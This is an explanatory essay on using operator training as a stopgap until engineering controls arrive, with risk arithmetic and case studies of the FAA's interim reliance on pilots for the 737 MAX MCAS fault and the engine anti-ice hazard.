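# Relying on operator training as an interim safeguard while engineering controls are developed

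## What it means to rely on training until a fix is ready

Operator training is an interim safeguard when an organisation knows about a hazard, has no engineered protection against it yet, and keeps the system running because operators have learned how to respond. An engineering control is a physical or software feature that removes or blocks a hazard without relying on someone to remember to act, such as a guard over a blade, a valve that closes by itself, or a software check that blocks a dangerous command. Designing and installing one can take months or years. Training is one of the administrative controls, which also include rules, procedures and warnings, and which reduce risk by changing what people do. The US nuclear regulator calls an interim safeguard of this kind a compensatory measure.

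The alternative to relying on training is to stop operating until the fix is ready. Grounding a fleet or shutting a plant costs money immediately, and stopping can also hurt people, since a hospital that withdraws a device may have no replacement. So there is often a reasonable case for continuing. That case depends on the factual claim that operators will catch the hazard often enough until the fix arrives, and this claim has three versions that need different evidence.

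- Existing training is enough. The organisation argues that operators already know what to do because the new hazard resembles a failure they have practised, as US aviation regulators did in 2018 when they pointed Boeing 737 MAX pilots to an existing emergency procedure. Here the evidence has to show that operators will recognise the resemblance under real conditions.
- New training closes the gap. The organisation concedes that operators did not know enough and teaches them. It then needs evidence that performance improved and that the improvement lasts.
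- Training works together with limits on operation, such as a lower speed, fewer hours or a ban on use in certain conditions. The limits make the hazard rarer or give people more time, so less rests on the operators. A limit that operators must remember to observe is itself an administrative control, however, and can fail in the same way.

### Why training ranks low

Safety specialists rank protections in a "hierarchy of controls". *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, lists five levels in order of preference: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. For example, the owner of a print shop with harmful solvent fumes could drop the process, switch to plant-based inks or install ventilation. Failing those, the owner could rotate staff and train them to limit their exposure, or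 hand out respirators.

Training is on the fourth level of the hierarchy of controls. NIOSH prefers the upper three levels because they control exposure "without significant human interaction", whereas the lower two require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. But engineering controls can cost more at the start, though they tend to be cheaper to run over the long term. A manager who expects the interim period to last a few months will therefore see training as the cheaper option, and may continue to see it that way as the period gets longer.

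People are the weaker protection for different reasons, depending on how they fail. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), separates errors, which are unintended, from violations, which are deliberate but usually well-meant departures from a rule. A mistake is an error of judgement that the person believes to be right, typically in a new or unexpected situation, and HSE considers training based on good procedures the key to avoiding it. A slip or lapse is an error in carrying out a familiar task, such as pressing the wrong button or forgetting a step. Highly practised people make slips because they no longer need to concentrate. HSE's position is that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, but better design can.

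As an interim measure, a training course may help a lot if operators fail because nobody told them about the hazard. It will do little if they fail because the warning light sits beside six others and they are in the ninth hour of a shift, and the completion records won't show the difference. In its guidance to medical device manufacturers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that changing the design usually works better than revising labels or training, because a label may be out of reach when it is needed and training "depends on memory".

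The hierarchy ranks controls by general effectiveness, but it does not settle any particular case. NIOSH accepts that administrative controls can be effective and calls them useful while employers are putting other controls in place. A drilled crew with plenty of time might well outperform a badly designed interlock. Still, the ranking shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to rely on the crew.

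### What regulators accept in the meantime

US law expressly permits interim reliance on people in at least one area. The workplace rule on respirators, 29 CFR 1910.134, requires employers to prevent air contamination with engineering controls as far as feasible. Under paragraph (a)(1), as printed in eCFR's *Respiratory protection*, employers must provide appropriate respirators where effective engineering controls are not feasible "or while they are being instituted". Although a respirator is equipment, it protects only a worker who fits it properly and keeps it on, so the rule is a useful model of what a regulator can demand when protection depends on human behaviour.

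An employer who relies on respirators must write a programme specific to the worksite and name a qualified person to run it. A health professional must evaluate each worker. Anyone who wears a tight-fitting mask must pass a fit test with the same make, model, style and size of mask they will use, before first use and at least once a year afterwards. The employer must also retrain workers every year, or sooner if a worker's handling of the respirator shows that they have not retained the skill. Each worker must be able to demonstrate the knowledge taught, and the employer must check the workplace to see whether the programme is working.

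The rule also quantifies the protection, which most interim training does not. In a quantitative fit test, which compares the concentration of a substance outside the mask with the concentration inside, a half mask must achieve a ratio of at least 100. At work, the employer may count on a protection factor of only 10 for an air-purifying half mask. For a full facepiece, the corresponding figures are 500 and 50. In both cases the protection factor is a tenth of the passing ratio, and it applies only while the employer keeps up the training, fit testing and maintenance. Multiplying this factor by the legal exposure limit gives the highest concentration in which the employer may use the mask. If the limit were 1 part per million, for example, a half mask would be acceptable up to 10 parts per million. In air that is immediately dangerous to life, the employer must supply far more protective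 equipment and station at least one person outside who is trained and equipped for rescue.

Paragraph (a)(1) sets no deadline for finishing the engineering work. The Teamsters, an American labour union, complain in *Respiratory Protection* that employers too often use respirators "as a permanent solution". This is an interested party's judgement rather than a count of cases, but it is what one would expect when a temporary permission has no end date.

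Medical-device rules also rank training low. ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. According to *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, a manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur. The next option is a protective measure such as a barrier, cover or alarm. Only if those do not reduce the risk enough does the manufacturer turn to "information for safety", meaning warnings and instructions, which can be delivered through user training. Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which governs medical devices, sets the same order of priority.

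Alarms rank above training, which is a little awkward because an alarm only helps someone notice the problem. Everything after that still depends on the person.

BSI explains that the standard requires the manufacturer to verify both that it has implemented a measure and that the measure is effective. A training course could easily pass the first check, with every user certified, and fail the second. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable and further control is impracticable, the manufacturer may weigh the risk against the device's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the choices are to modify the device, restrict its use or abandon development. ISO leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer but requires objective criteria for it, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk remained was acceptable.

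Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations apply mainly to sites that handle large quantities of dangerous substances. If a company running such a site counts people among its necessary safety measures, HSE's *Human Factors Delivery Guide* (2022) says the company should address human reliability "with the same rigour as technical and engineering measures". By this standard, a company that relies on a control-room operator should know the operator's task as well as it knows the pressure at which a relief valve opens. HSE advises organisations in general to design out the potential for human failure where they can, and adds that reliance on procedures and training is "unlikely to be sufficient".

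HSE's *The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (2021), written for oil and gas installations, calls for analysis of safety-critical tasks to show that people can perform them reliably when required. Inspectors ask for the task analyses and the training records. Offshore, they pick one or two critical tasks and have staff walk and talk them through. The guide starts from the premise that even well-motivated, highly experienced people make errors, so the common defence that the crew is very good is not enough.

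### What the operator has to do, and how fast

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to run. A human action that the argument counts as part of the protection is called a credited operator action. The claim that "the operator will respond" is too vague to check, because the operator has to notice a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it, all before harm occurs. FDA recommends a similar breakdown for device users, with analysts examining the perception, thinking and physical action that each step requires. A signal might be impossible to detect, or easy to detect but also easy to misread. The user might act too late or be physically unable to perform the right action.

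Training can teach operators to diagnose a problem and let them rehearse the response. It helps much less with noticing the problem, which depends heavily on displays, noise, workload and whatever else the operator is doing.

The time margin is the time available before harm occurs minus the time people need to notice, diagnose, decide and act. In a hypothetical case, harm follows ten minutes after the first sign of trouble. An operator who needs three minutes to notice, four to diagnose, one to decide and one to act has a margin of one minute. If the fault resembles a routine one and diagnosis takes six minutes instead, the margin is minus one minute, and no amount of practice in the final action can make it positive. A margin based on average times can hide this problem, because half the crews may be slower.

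Human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails to perform a required action correctly and in time. It depends on the task and the conditions, so a general error rate for "a trained pilot" or "a nurse" means little. The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps. If an action has four independent steps and an operator gets each one right 97 times in 100, the whole action still fails more than 11 times in 100.

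Estimates of the probability of human failure sometimes come from records or simulator trials, and sometimes from expert judgement. Common pitfalls listed by HSE include giving precise, usually very low, probabilities without documenting the assumptions or data behind them, and assuming that an operator will always be present, detect the problem and act immediately. FDA cautions that a trial may understate problems because the participants were unrealistically well trained, capable or careful. A crew that knows a test is coming is also more likely to notice the problem than it would be during normal work.

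That last difficulty is worse for jobs that mostly involve watching a machine that usually works. The longer people watch for a rare signal, the more likely they are to miss it or respond late, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. The two can occur together but call for different remedies. Shorter shifts may help a tired observer but will do less for an alert one who sees the contrary evidence and trusts the machine anyway. Either way, a failure rate measured in a short, busy simulator session probably underestimates the rate in the sixth hour of an uneventful shift.

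A seeded test avoids some of this. The organisation inserts a known hazard or error without warning, under safe conditions, and counts how often people catch it.

### The arithmetic of an interim

A simple formula ties these quantities together:

expected accidents = hazard events per year × probability that the operator fails × years of interim operation

A hazard event is an occasion when the operator must act to prevent an accident, and events are counted across the whole fleet or plant. The formula assumes that no other barrier would prevent the accident and that both rates stay constant. Training affects only the second term. Limits on operation can reduce the first term, and may also reduce the second if they give operators more time to act. The third term depends on how quickly the engineering fix arrives, which operators do not control.

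A hypothetical system has 0.1 hazard events a year, and its operators fail to prevent an accident 1 time in 10. Over six months, the expected number of accidents is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, which many organisations would accept to avoid a shutdown. Over sixteen years, the time the US nuclear regulator took to close the issue of blocked cooling-water sumps, it rises to 0.16. If the estimated failure rate was too optimistic and operators really fail 1 time in 2, the expected number of accidents is 0.025 over six months and 0.8 over sixteen years.

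| Operator failure rate (invented) | Expected accidents over six months | Expected accidents over sixteen years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.025 | 0.8 |

An expected value of 0.8 accidents means about a 55% chance of at least one, if hazard events arrive independently. The error in the failure rate multiplied the risk by five, and the longer interim multiplied it by 32. A wrong failure rate is therefore less dangerous when the interim is short, so an organisation with poor evidence about its operators has more reason to set an early end date.

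The organisation can also use the formula to set a deadline for the fix. If it will tolerate 0.01 expected accidents (another invented figure), it has one year at a failure rate of 1 in 10, or about ten weeks at 1 in 2.

Running for months without an accident is almost no evidence that the training works. Hazard events are so rare that six months without an accident is 99.5% likely if operators fail 1 time in 10 and about 97.5% likely if they fail 1 time in 2. Twenty seeded tests would be much more informative, because operators should miss about two at the lower failure rate and about ten at the higher one.

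The failure rate will probably rise over time, because skills fade, trained people leave, and a warning that felt urgent in the first month is easy to ignore by the third year. The respirator rule requires annual retraining and fit testing to counter this decline. An organisation that trains everyone once and then waits for the fix is in effect assuming that the failure rate won't rise.

Sometimes an organisation has documented the training and claimed credit for it, but nobody has shown that it reduces the risk as much as the claim requires. That is nominal assurance. The training may be doing its job all the same, and an accident-free record cannot settle the question. Four questions therefore apply to every case:

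1. What evidence supported the human failure rate? Measured performance under realistic conditions counts for more than expert judgement, and attendance records count for very little.
2. How much time did people have, from the first sign they could detect to the point where harm became unavoidable, and how much did they need?
3. What was the end date, and who had the power to extend it?
4. What finding or event would have stopped operation, and did anyone write it down before the interim began?

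## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

In November 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, let airlines keep flying the new Boeing 737 MAX despite a known fault that could push the aircraft into a dive. The FAA argued that pilots already knew an emergency procedure for stopping such a dive, so they could keep passengers safe while Boeing rewrote the software. The arrangement ended four months later, when a second aircraft crashed and killed 157 people. The case is unusually well documented because a congressional committee obtained the FAA's estimate of how many people might die if the fault remained.

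### How one faulty sensor pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX is a redesign of an airliner that dates from 1967. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, explained to the Senate that the MAX's new engines tended to lift the nose at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s, so it added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

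MCAS was software that lowered the aircraft's nose when a sensor showed too high an angle of attack. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small tail wing whose angle pilots adjust, or "trim", to hold the aircraft steady. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used the reading from only one. Boeing's system of the same name on a military tanker compared the readings from both sensors, according to HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*.

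If its one sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse each push with electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To end the cycle, they had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim. After that, they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

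Boeing knew that a sensor could fail. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on an aviation engineer's blog, reports that Boeing assumed a malfunction would move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 units and that pilots could cope by pulling on the column alone. In 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it more power over the stabiliser. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents that Boeing did not repeat several of its earlier tests. That June, after a test pilot had trouble countering repeated activations, one Boeing engineer asked another whether this was a safety problem. His colleague thought not, except that a pilot could fight the system and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far from where level flight required it.

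On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that was sending false readings. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had no way of knowing that MCAS was responsible, because Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to approve removing it from the crew manual, and the FAA had agreed.

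### The emergency directive

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November. The next day the FAA issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018), a legally binding order. It gave airlines three days to revise the flight manual so that pilots would respond to the fault with the existing "runaway stabilizer" procedure. Pilots first disengage the autopilot and control the aircraft with the column and electric trim. If the trim moves when they relax the column, they set the cutout switches to CUTOUT. If the stabilizer still runs away, they hold the trim wheel and turn it by hand.

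In a note added for the MAX, the FAA warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause the aircraft to trim nose down in increments lasting up to 10 seconds, and said the cutout switches had to stay off for the rest of the flight. The FAA listed nine signs of the fault, some or all of which might appear. They included a stick shaker (which vibrates the column to warn of a stall) on one side only, disagreement between the two pilots' speed or altitude readings, and an autopilot that would not engage. Another was an alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked on fewer than 20% of MAX aircraft.

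Neither Boeing's document nor the FAA's contains the name MCAS. Boeing referred to "the pitch trim system". The FAA's closest reference was to a flight-computer command that improves "longitudinal handling characteristics", which few pilots would have recognised as a new automatic system. The FAA had named MCAS in a draft but then removed the name.

Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later told Congress that the agency had left out the name MCAS because it appeared nowhere in the pilots' manuals and might confuse them in an emergency. Recognising a runaway stabiliser, in the FAA's view, mattered more at that moment than working out which system had caused it. That is sensible for a checklist, which pilots read when they have only seconds to act, but it is a much weaker reason to keep them uninformed on the ground, where they have time to learn the name and what the system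 does.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with machines, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". Pilots had no mental model of how MCAS worked, and the fault would look different from the runaway trim they had practised. A classic runaway continues until somebody stops it, whereas MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches and then started again. The FAA had also ordered no training on how to recognise the fault.

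In the December version of its directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the FAA estimated that compliance would take one hour of work, or $85, for each of 45 aircraft registered in the United States. The whole American fleet could therefore comply for $3,825 without any simulator training. This was the first version of the training claim, that existing training is enough, but the FAA had no measurement showing that pilots would see the failure's resemblance to one they had trained for.

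Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information. Most MAX crews learned then that the system existed. At a meeting on 27 November, an official of the American Airlines pilots' union complained that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". When challenged that MCAS depended on a single sensor, one of Boeing's representatives argued that the trained pilot was part of the system and therefore the backup. In safety-case terms, Boeing was treating a pilot action as a safeguard without having described that action to pilots.

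The directive also lacked an end date. The FAA called it "interim action" and wrote that it "might consider further rulemaking" if someone later identified a final action. But Dickson wrote to Congress that the FAA had already determined, when it issued the directive, that the permanent answer was a design change. If so, the FAA could have put a deadline in the directive. Boeing's representatives told the union that the fix might take about six weeks, while the FAA expected it by July 2019. The directive did not specify what finding would ground the fleet in the meantime.

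### How the FAA calculated the risk

To estimate the danger from a known fault, the FAA uses a method called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. It combines the size of the fleet, the chance that a part fails, the chance that the failure ends in a crash, and the number of people who would die. FAA staff completed one for MCAS on 3 December 2018, and a review board in the agency's Seattle office considered it on 11 December. As the House Transportation Committee reconstructs it, the analysis has these parts:

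1. The fleet would eventually number 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 years. If every aircraft flew for the full period, that would be 144,000 aircraft-years.
2. Sensors would sometimes fail high and set off MCAS.
3. With the directive in force, 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The other crew would crash.
4. A crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.
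5. Without new software, the fleet would suffer more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years.

The sensor-failure rate can be estimated from the number of crashes. If 1 crew in 100 fails and there are 15 crashes, the fleet must face about 1,500 dangerous activations over its life, or roughly one every 96 aircraft-years. This is a simplification, because it assumes that only the crew's response determines whether an activation ends in a crash.

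The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes already assumes that its directive would save 99 flights out of 100. The estimate covers 30 years, but the FAA never proposed to let the plane fly that long with only the directive in place. According to FlightGlobal, Dickson said that the agency ran the analysis to help decide how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS. The lifetime figure shows that a fix is necessary, but how long the FAA can wait for it depends on the risk per month.

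The MAX fleet was still small, with 387 aircraft by March 2019. Eight months of flying by 387 aircraft, from the directive to the expected fix in July, comes to 258 aircraft-years. So:

expected crashes before the fix = 15 × (258 ÷ 144,000) ≈ 0.027

That puts the chance of another airliner crashing before July at slightly under 3%. Whether that was tolerable is debatable, but it looks much less alarming than 15 crashes, which helps explain why a conscientious official might have let the fleet fly.

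The same 258 aircraft-years would produce about 2.7 dangerous activations. Under the FAA's assumptions, two or three crews would probably have to save their aircraft before the software arrived. The safety of those flights depended on whether crews would succeed 99 times in 100, as assumed.

| Crews who fail | Expected crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in eight months | Chance of at least one in eight months |
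|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.027 | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 75 | 0.13 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.3 | 74% |

Only the first lifetime figure comes from the FAA, and the others are calculated from it. Press accounts of the analysis give a fleet life of 30 to 45 years. Compared with a 30-year life, a 45-year life would cut the expected crashes in eight months by a third. This uncertainty matters far less than the uncertainty in the crew failure rate, which could plausibly be wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

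Suppose the FAA regarded the 0.027 expected crashes as the most it could accept. The fleet would reach that limit in eight months at a failure rate of 1 in 100, in about 24 days at 1 in 10, and in five days at 1 in 2. No software team could have finished a fix within 24 days, so a regulator who believed either of the two higher rates would have had to ground the aircraft.

The Lion Air 610 crash had already given reason to doubt the 99% figure. By then the MAX had been in service for 17 months and the fleet had grown to roughly 240 aircraft, which gives about 170 aircraft-years of flying. At a crew failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of a crash in that time was less than 2%. Crews who had read the directive might do much better than the Lion Air crew, who had no directive to guide them. But the 99% figure then depended on how much difference a manual revision had made in less than a month,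 and the FAA had not tested this.

### How quickly pilots react

The House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a December 2019 hearing, opens with a statement by the committee's Democratic chair, Peter DeFazio. He said that the 99-in-100 assumption also depended on crews responding within 10 seconds, amid several alarms. The FAA's general guidance was even stricter, giving pilots four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser.

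Boeing had evidence that this could be too optimistic. In late 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation in a flight simulator. He judged the outcome "catastrophic", meaning he would have lost the aircraft. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee it could find no record of telling the FAA. When asked whether the FAA had known about the test when it issued the directive, Dickson said only that the agency knew an MCAS failure could resemble a runaway stabiliser, which pilots train for.

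Test pilots know the aircraft better than almost anyone, and a pilot in a simulator expects something to go wrong. If this pilot could miss the 10-second limit, an airline crew on a routine departure could surely miss it too. One slow response does not establish a failure rate, so the obvious next step would have been to test ordinary crews on the fault and count the failures.

In Boeing's simulator tests during development, pilots made the stabiliser move and then responded to that movement, according to HeraldNet. They did not simulate the failed sensor that would cause it, so they did not face the other warnings that the failure would trigger. In both crashes, the failed sensor set off the stick shaker and made the instruments disagree. According to the House Transportation Committee, the NTSB later found that Boeing had not accounted for these warnings when it assumed a four-second response.

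Startle also delays a pilot's response. The committee cites a 2016 doctoral dissertation from the University of North Dakota, which concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain full mental ability after a startling event. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed on the Hudson River in 2009, testified that the effect is "real and it is huge". A pilot may still perform a well-drilled action during those seconds, but in the 737 MAX the pilot first had to work out which drill applied.

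The time available is harder to state than the time needed because it depended on what the crew did. A crew that kept trimming the nose back up could stay in the air for minutes, as the Lion Air pilots did, but might correct too little or too late after any MCAS activation. If the crew only pulled on the column, the aircraft would be badly mistrimmed after one or two activations. The FAA therefore needed to know how many crews would take all the right steps in the right order, which it could not determine from a single reaction time.

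### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019 flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Just after takeoff, a sensor on the captain's side began giving false readings and his stick shaker started. MCAS then pushed the nose down twice. The captain partly trimmed it back up, and about 35 seconds after the first activation the first officer called for the cutout switches. The captain agreed and they used them, so this crew had recognised the fault and applied the central step of the procedure.

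The stabiliser was still set well nose-down when the pilots cut the power to it, so both had to keep pulling on their columns to hold the aircraft up. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. The engines had stayed at takeoff thrust, and by then the aircraft was flying above its maximum permitted speed. More than two minutes later the electric trim was working again, almost certainly because somebody had switched it back on. The pilots made two brief nose-up inputs. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after takeoff.

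The trim wheel was hard to turn largely because the pilots were pulling back on the control columns. Pulling back moves the elevators, the hinged panels at the rear of the stabiliser, and the air pressing on them puts a heavy load on the mechanism the wheel turns. These loads generally increase with speed. Satcom Guru (2019) disputes that speed by itself prevented manual trim, and argues that speed would have helped the crew trim the nose up if they had not also been pulling. On either account, the crew could relieve the load only by easing the columns forward, which would let the nose drop when the aircraft was already close to the ground.

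To recover, the crew needed to bring the stabiliser back with the electric trim before flipping the cutout switches. The FAA had mentioned this in the directive, but only near the end of the note and as something pilots "can" do. It did not warn that the trim wheel might be too heavy to turn if they skipped this step. The FAA stated more clearly that the switches should stay in CUTOUT for the rest of the flight, but the crew did not leave them there.

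Investigators still disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. In their final report of December 2022, the Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The US agency agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but said the report paid too little attention to the crew, who in its view could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures in place at the time. The French agency made a similar criticism and pointed to poor coordination between the pilots, especially before MCAS first activated. The Ethiopians also attributed the sensor failure to electrical defects in the aircraft, while the Americans thought an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor.

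The US and French agencies may well be right about the crew, but that would do little to justify the interim measure, which depended on nearly every crew succeeding, including those who coordinated poorly and were slow to reduce thrust. If a better crew would have survived, the FAA needed evidence about how many crews would have performed that well.

A crash at this point was also unlikely according to the FAA's figures. From the directive to 10 March, the growing fleet flew about 107 aircraft-years. The chance of a crash in that time was about 1% if 1 crew in 100 fails, and a little over 40% if 1 in 2 does. A single crash is not enough to establish the true rate, and sensors may have failed more often than the FAA expected, but the crash is much more consistent with a high crew failure rate than a low one.

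### Whether the FAA should have grounded the fleet earlier

The FAA completed another risk analysis on 12 March 2019 and grounded the MAX the next day. The House committee thought the FAA should have acted in December, when the agency's own staff were predicting 15 crashes. The committee called the 99-in-100 assumption a gross overestimate and described the decision to keep flying as gambling with public safety. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, and its tone is often prosecutorial, but the main documents it relies on come from the FAA and Boeing.

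According to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, an FAA spokesman defended the method in general terms, saying that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach. That may be true of some inputs, such as the assumption that nobody survives a crash, but a 1% crew failure rate was hardly conservative.

Dickson also told the hearing that the FAA did not know the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. The formal investigation took a year. In his written answers, however, he said the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to trim the nose down. Uncertainty about the cause could in any case justify either waiting for more facts before grounding a fleet or grounding it until more was known.

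Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's top safety official, defended the reliance on crews more directly. He told committee staff that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them in many other scenarios. Airliners do depend on pilots to handle engine failures and fires, but pilots rehearse those emergencies and know that the systems involved exist. Bahrami also said he was not familiar with the details of the December analysis, so he did not have its central assumption to consider. In February 2019, he and his colleagues briefed DeFazio and another committee member and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

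Boeing maintained that everyone had followed the established process. It told FlightGlobal that its own risk analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that the FAA's review board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until new software was ready. Boeing's internal papers show more concern. On 6 November its safety review board put the problem in a category called "other". Slides in the House Transportation Committee's hearing record show that the board later reclassified it as an aircraft-level safety issue, because the chance that an inappropriate crew response would lead to disaster was above one in a billion per flight.

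In January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only from written material, the lowest level of training. That same month, the FAA began its first detailed review of how MCAS worked. Staff were still circulating a draft of the review when flight 302 crashed, and the agency never finished it. The FAA had therefore relied on pilots to manage MCAS for about two months before it began to examine the system closely.

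The FAA's strongest defense is its low estimate of the short-term risk, which rested on a crew failure rate that nobody had measured. Airlines could have tested a few dozen crews within weeks by seeding the fault into simulator sessions, with all the alarms sounding. If 1 crew in 10 fails, a test of 30 crews should produce about three failures, whereas at 1 in 100 there is a 74% chance of seeing none.

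### The fix and the new rules

The engineering work took far longer than six weeks. In August 2020 the FAA proposed to replace the interim order after determining that "final corrective action is necessary" (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2020). The final directive, issued that November, required new flight-control and display software, revised crew procedures, wiring changes, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors and a readiness flight for each aircraft (FAA, 2020). The new software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS from acting when they disagree, so protection against a single bad sensor no longer starts with the pilots diagnosing the problem.

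Investigators also challenged the assumptions about how quickly pilots react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, recommended that the FAA re-examine its standards for how long pilots need to identify and respond to a problem. The panel acknowledged that these standards had worked well for decades but said they might not suit complex, integrated aircraft in which one failure sets off several others (JATR, 2019). The NTSB issued its own recommendations to the FAA on these assumptions in September 2019.

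Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It strengthened the FAA's direct oversight of certification and added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluations of human performance. Section 130 ordered an independent review of TARAM by the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the US government. The reviewers made 13 recommendations in *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), including better use of system safety assessments in the risk calculation. But the FAA declined to discuss with them the December 2018 analysis that had prompted the review, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

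The Transportation Department's inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent safety decisions, such as whether to ground a fleet, update the TARAM handbook, and check whether its numerical risk guidelines still meet its needs. HSToday reported that the FAA agreed. A documented process would at least show who had seen the crew failure rate and accepted it.

Some of the engineering changes are still to come. On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the largest version, the 737 MAX 10, with an enhanced angle-of-attack system. That certification set deadlines for the other models, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. From October 2027 any newly certificated 737 must have the enhanced angle-of-attack and alerting protections, and airlines must update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. The changes also let pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings,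 which would have removed one distraction both crews faced.

Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026. Until airlines update them, pilots who get a false stall warning may still have to fly with the stick shaker running and rely on their training to disregard it. Pilots depend on training for much less than they did in 2018, because a single faulty sensor can no longer set off repeated MCAS commands, and this reliance now has an end date.

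## The five-minute limit on 737 MAX engine anti-ice

In August 2023 the FAA again relied on 737 MAX pilots to control a known fault while Boeing designed a fix, this time by remembering to turn off the engine anti-ice system. This arrangement has lasted years longer than the MCAS directive, apparently without an accident, so it is a better candidate for an interim measure that worked. It is also harder to judge, because few signs would distinguish a working procedure from good luck.

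### How the heater can damage the engine

Ice that forms on the front of an engine pod can break off into the engine, so airliners heat the inlet with hot air drawn from the engine. On older 737s the inlet is metal, and a crew that forgot to turn the heat off only wasted energy. The MAX has a carbon-composite inlet. Heating it in dry air for about five minutes can start to damage the structure, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules*.

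This happens only at certain combinations of altitude, air temperature and engine speed. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, described the dangerous conditions as level flight between 20,000 and 30,000 feet in dry air at around 10°C. That figure is probably the reading from the aircraft's temperature probe, which includes heating from the aircraft's own speed, but even that reading is rare at those heights.

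If the inner wall of the inlet fails, the whole inlet can come off. The FAA warned that debris could break a cabin window or hit the wing or tail, which could make the aircraft uncontrollable. Losing the inlet would also add so much drag that the aircraft might run out of fuel on some routes.

Inlet parts have come off older 737s after fan blades broke. The FAA found that in one case, debris damaged the fuselage and the cabin lost pressure. A passenger died on a Southwest Airlines 737 in 2018 when debris from a broken engine cowl smashed a window. Each of those failures involved one engine, but Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, told The Seattle Times that overheating could damage both engines on the same flight.

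### The August 2023 directive

The FAA issued Airworthiness Directive 2023-15-05 on 31 July 2023, after learning in June that flight tests and analysis had shown that using engine anti-ice outside icing conditions could damage the inlet. The directive took effect on 25 August and gave airlines 15 days to change the flight manual. The new text forbids pilots to use engine anti-ice in flight except in "actual or anticipated icing conditions" and cautions that any other use may severely damage the inlet. The five-minute figure is the time before damage becomes possible. It appears in the FAA's explanation but not in the manual text, so the manual gives pilots no five-minute allowance.

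The FAA also stopped allowing airlines to dispatch an aircraft with an anti-ice valve locked open, because the heat would stay on even if the pilots remembered to turn it off. This ban is easier to enforce than the change to the manual because staff can check the valve before takeoff.

US agencies normally propose a rule and take comments before adopting it. The FAA found that the risk to passengers justified immediate action, so it adopted the directive first and accepted comments afterwards, until 25 September. It was still willing to let pilots manage the hazard until Boeing had a fix. Relying on pilots is consistent with that urgency if the manual change removes most of the risk, but the directive contains no estimate of how much it removes.

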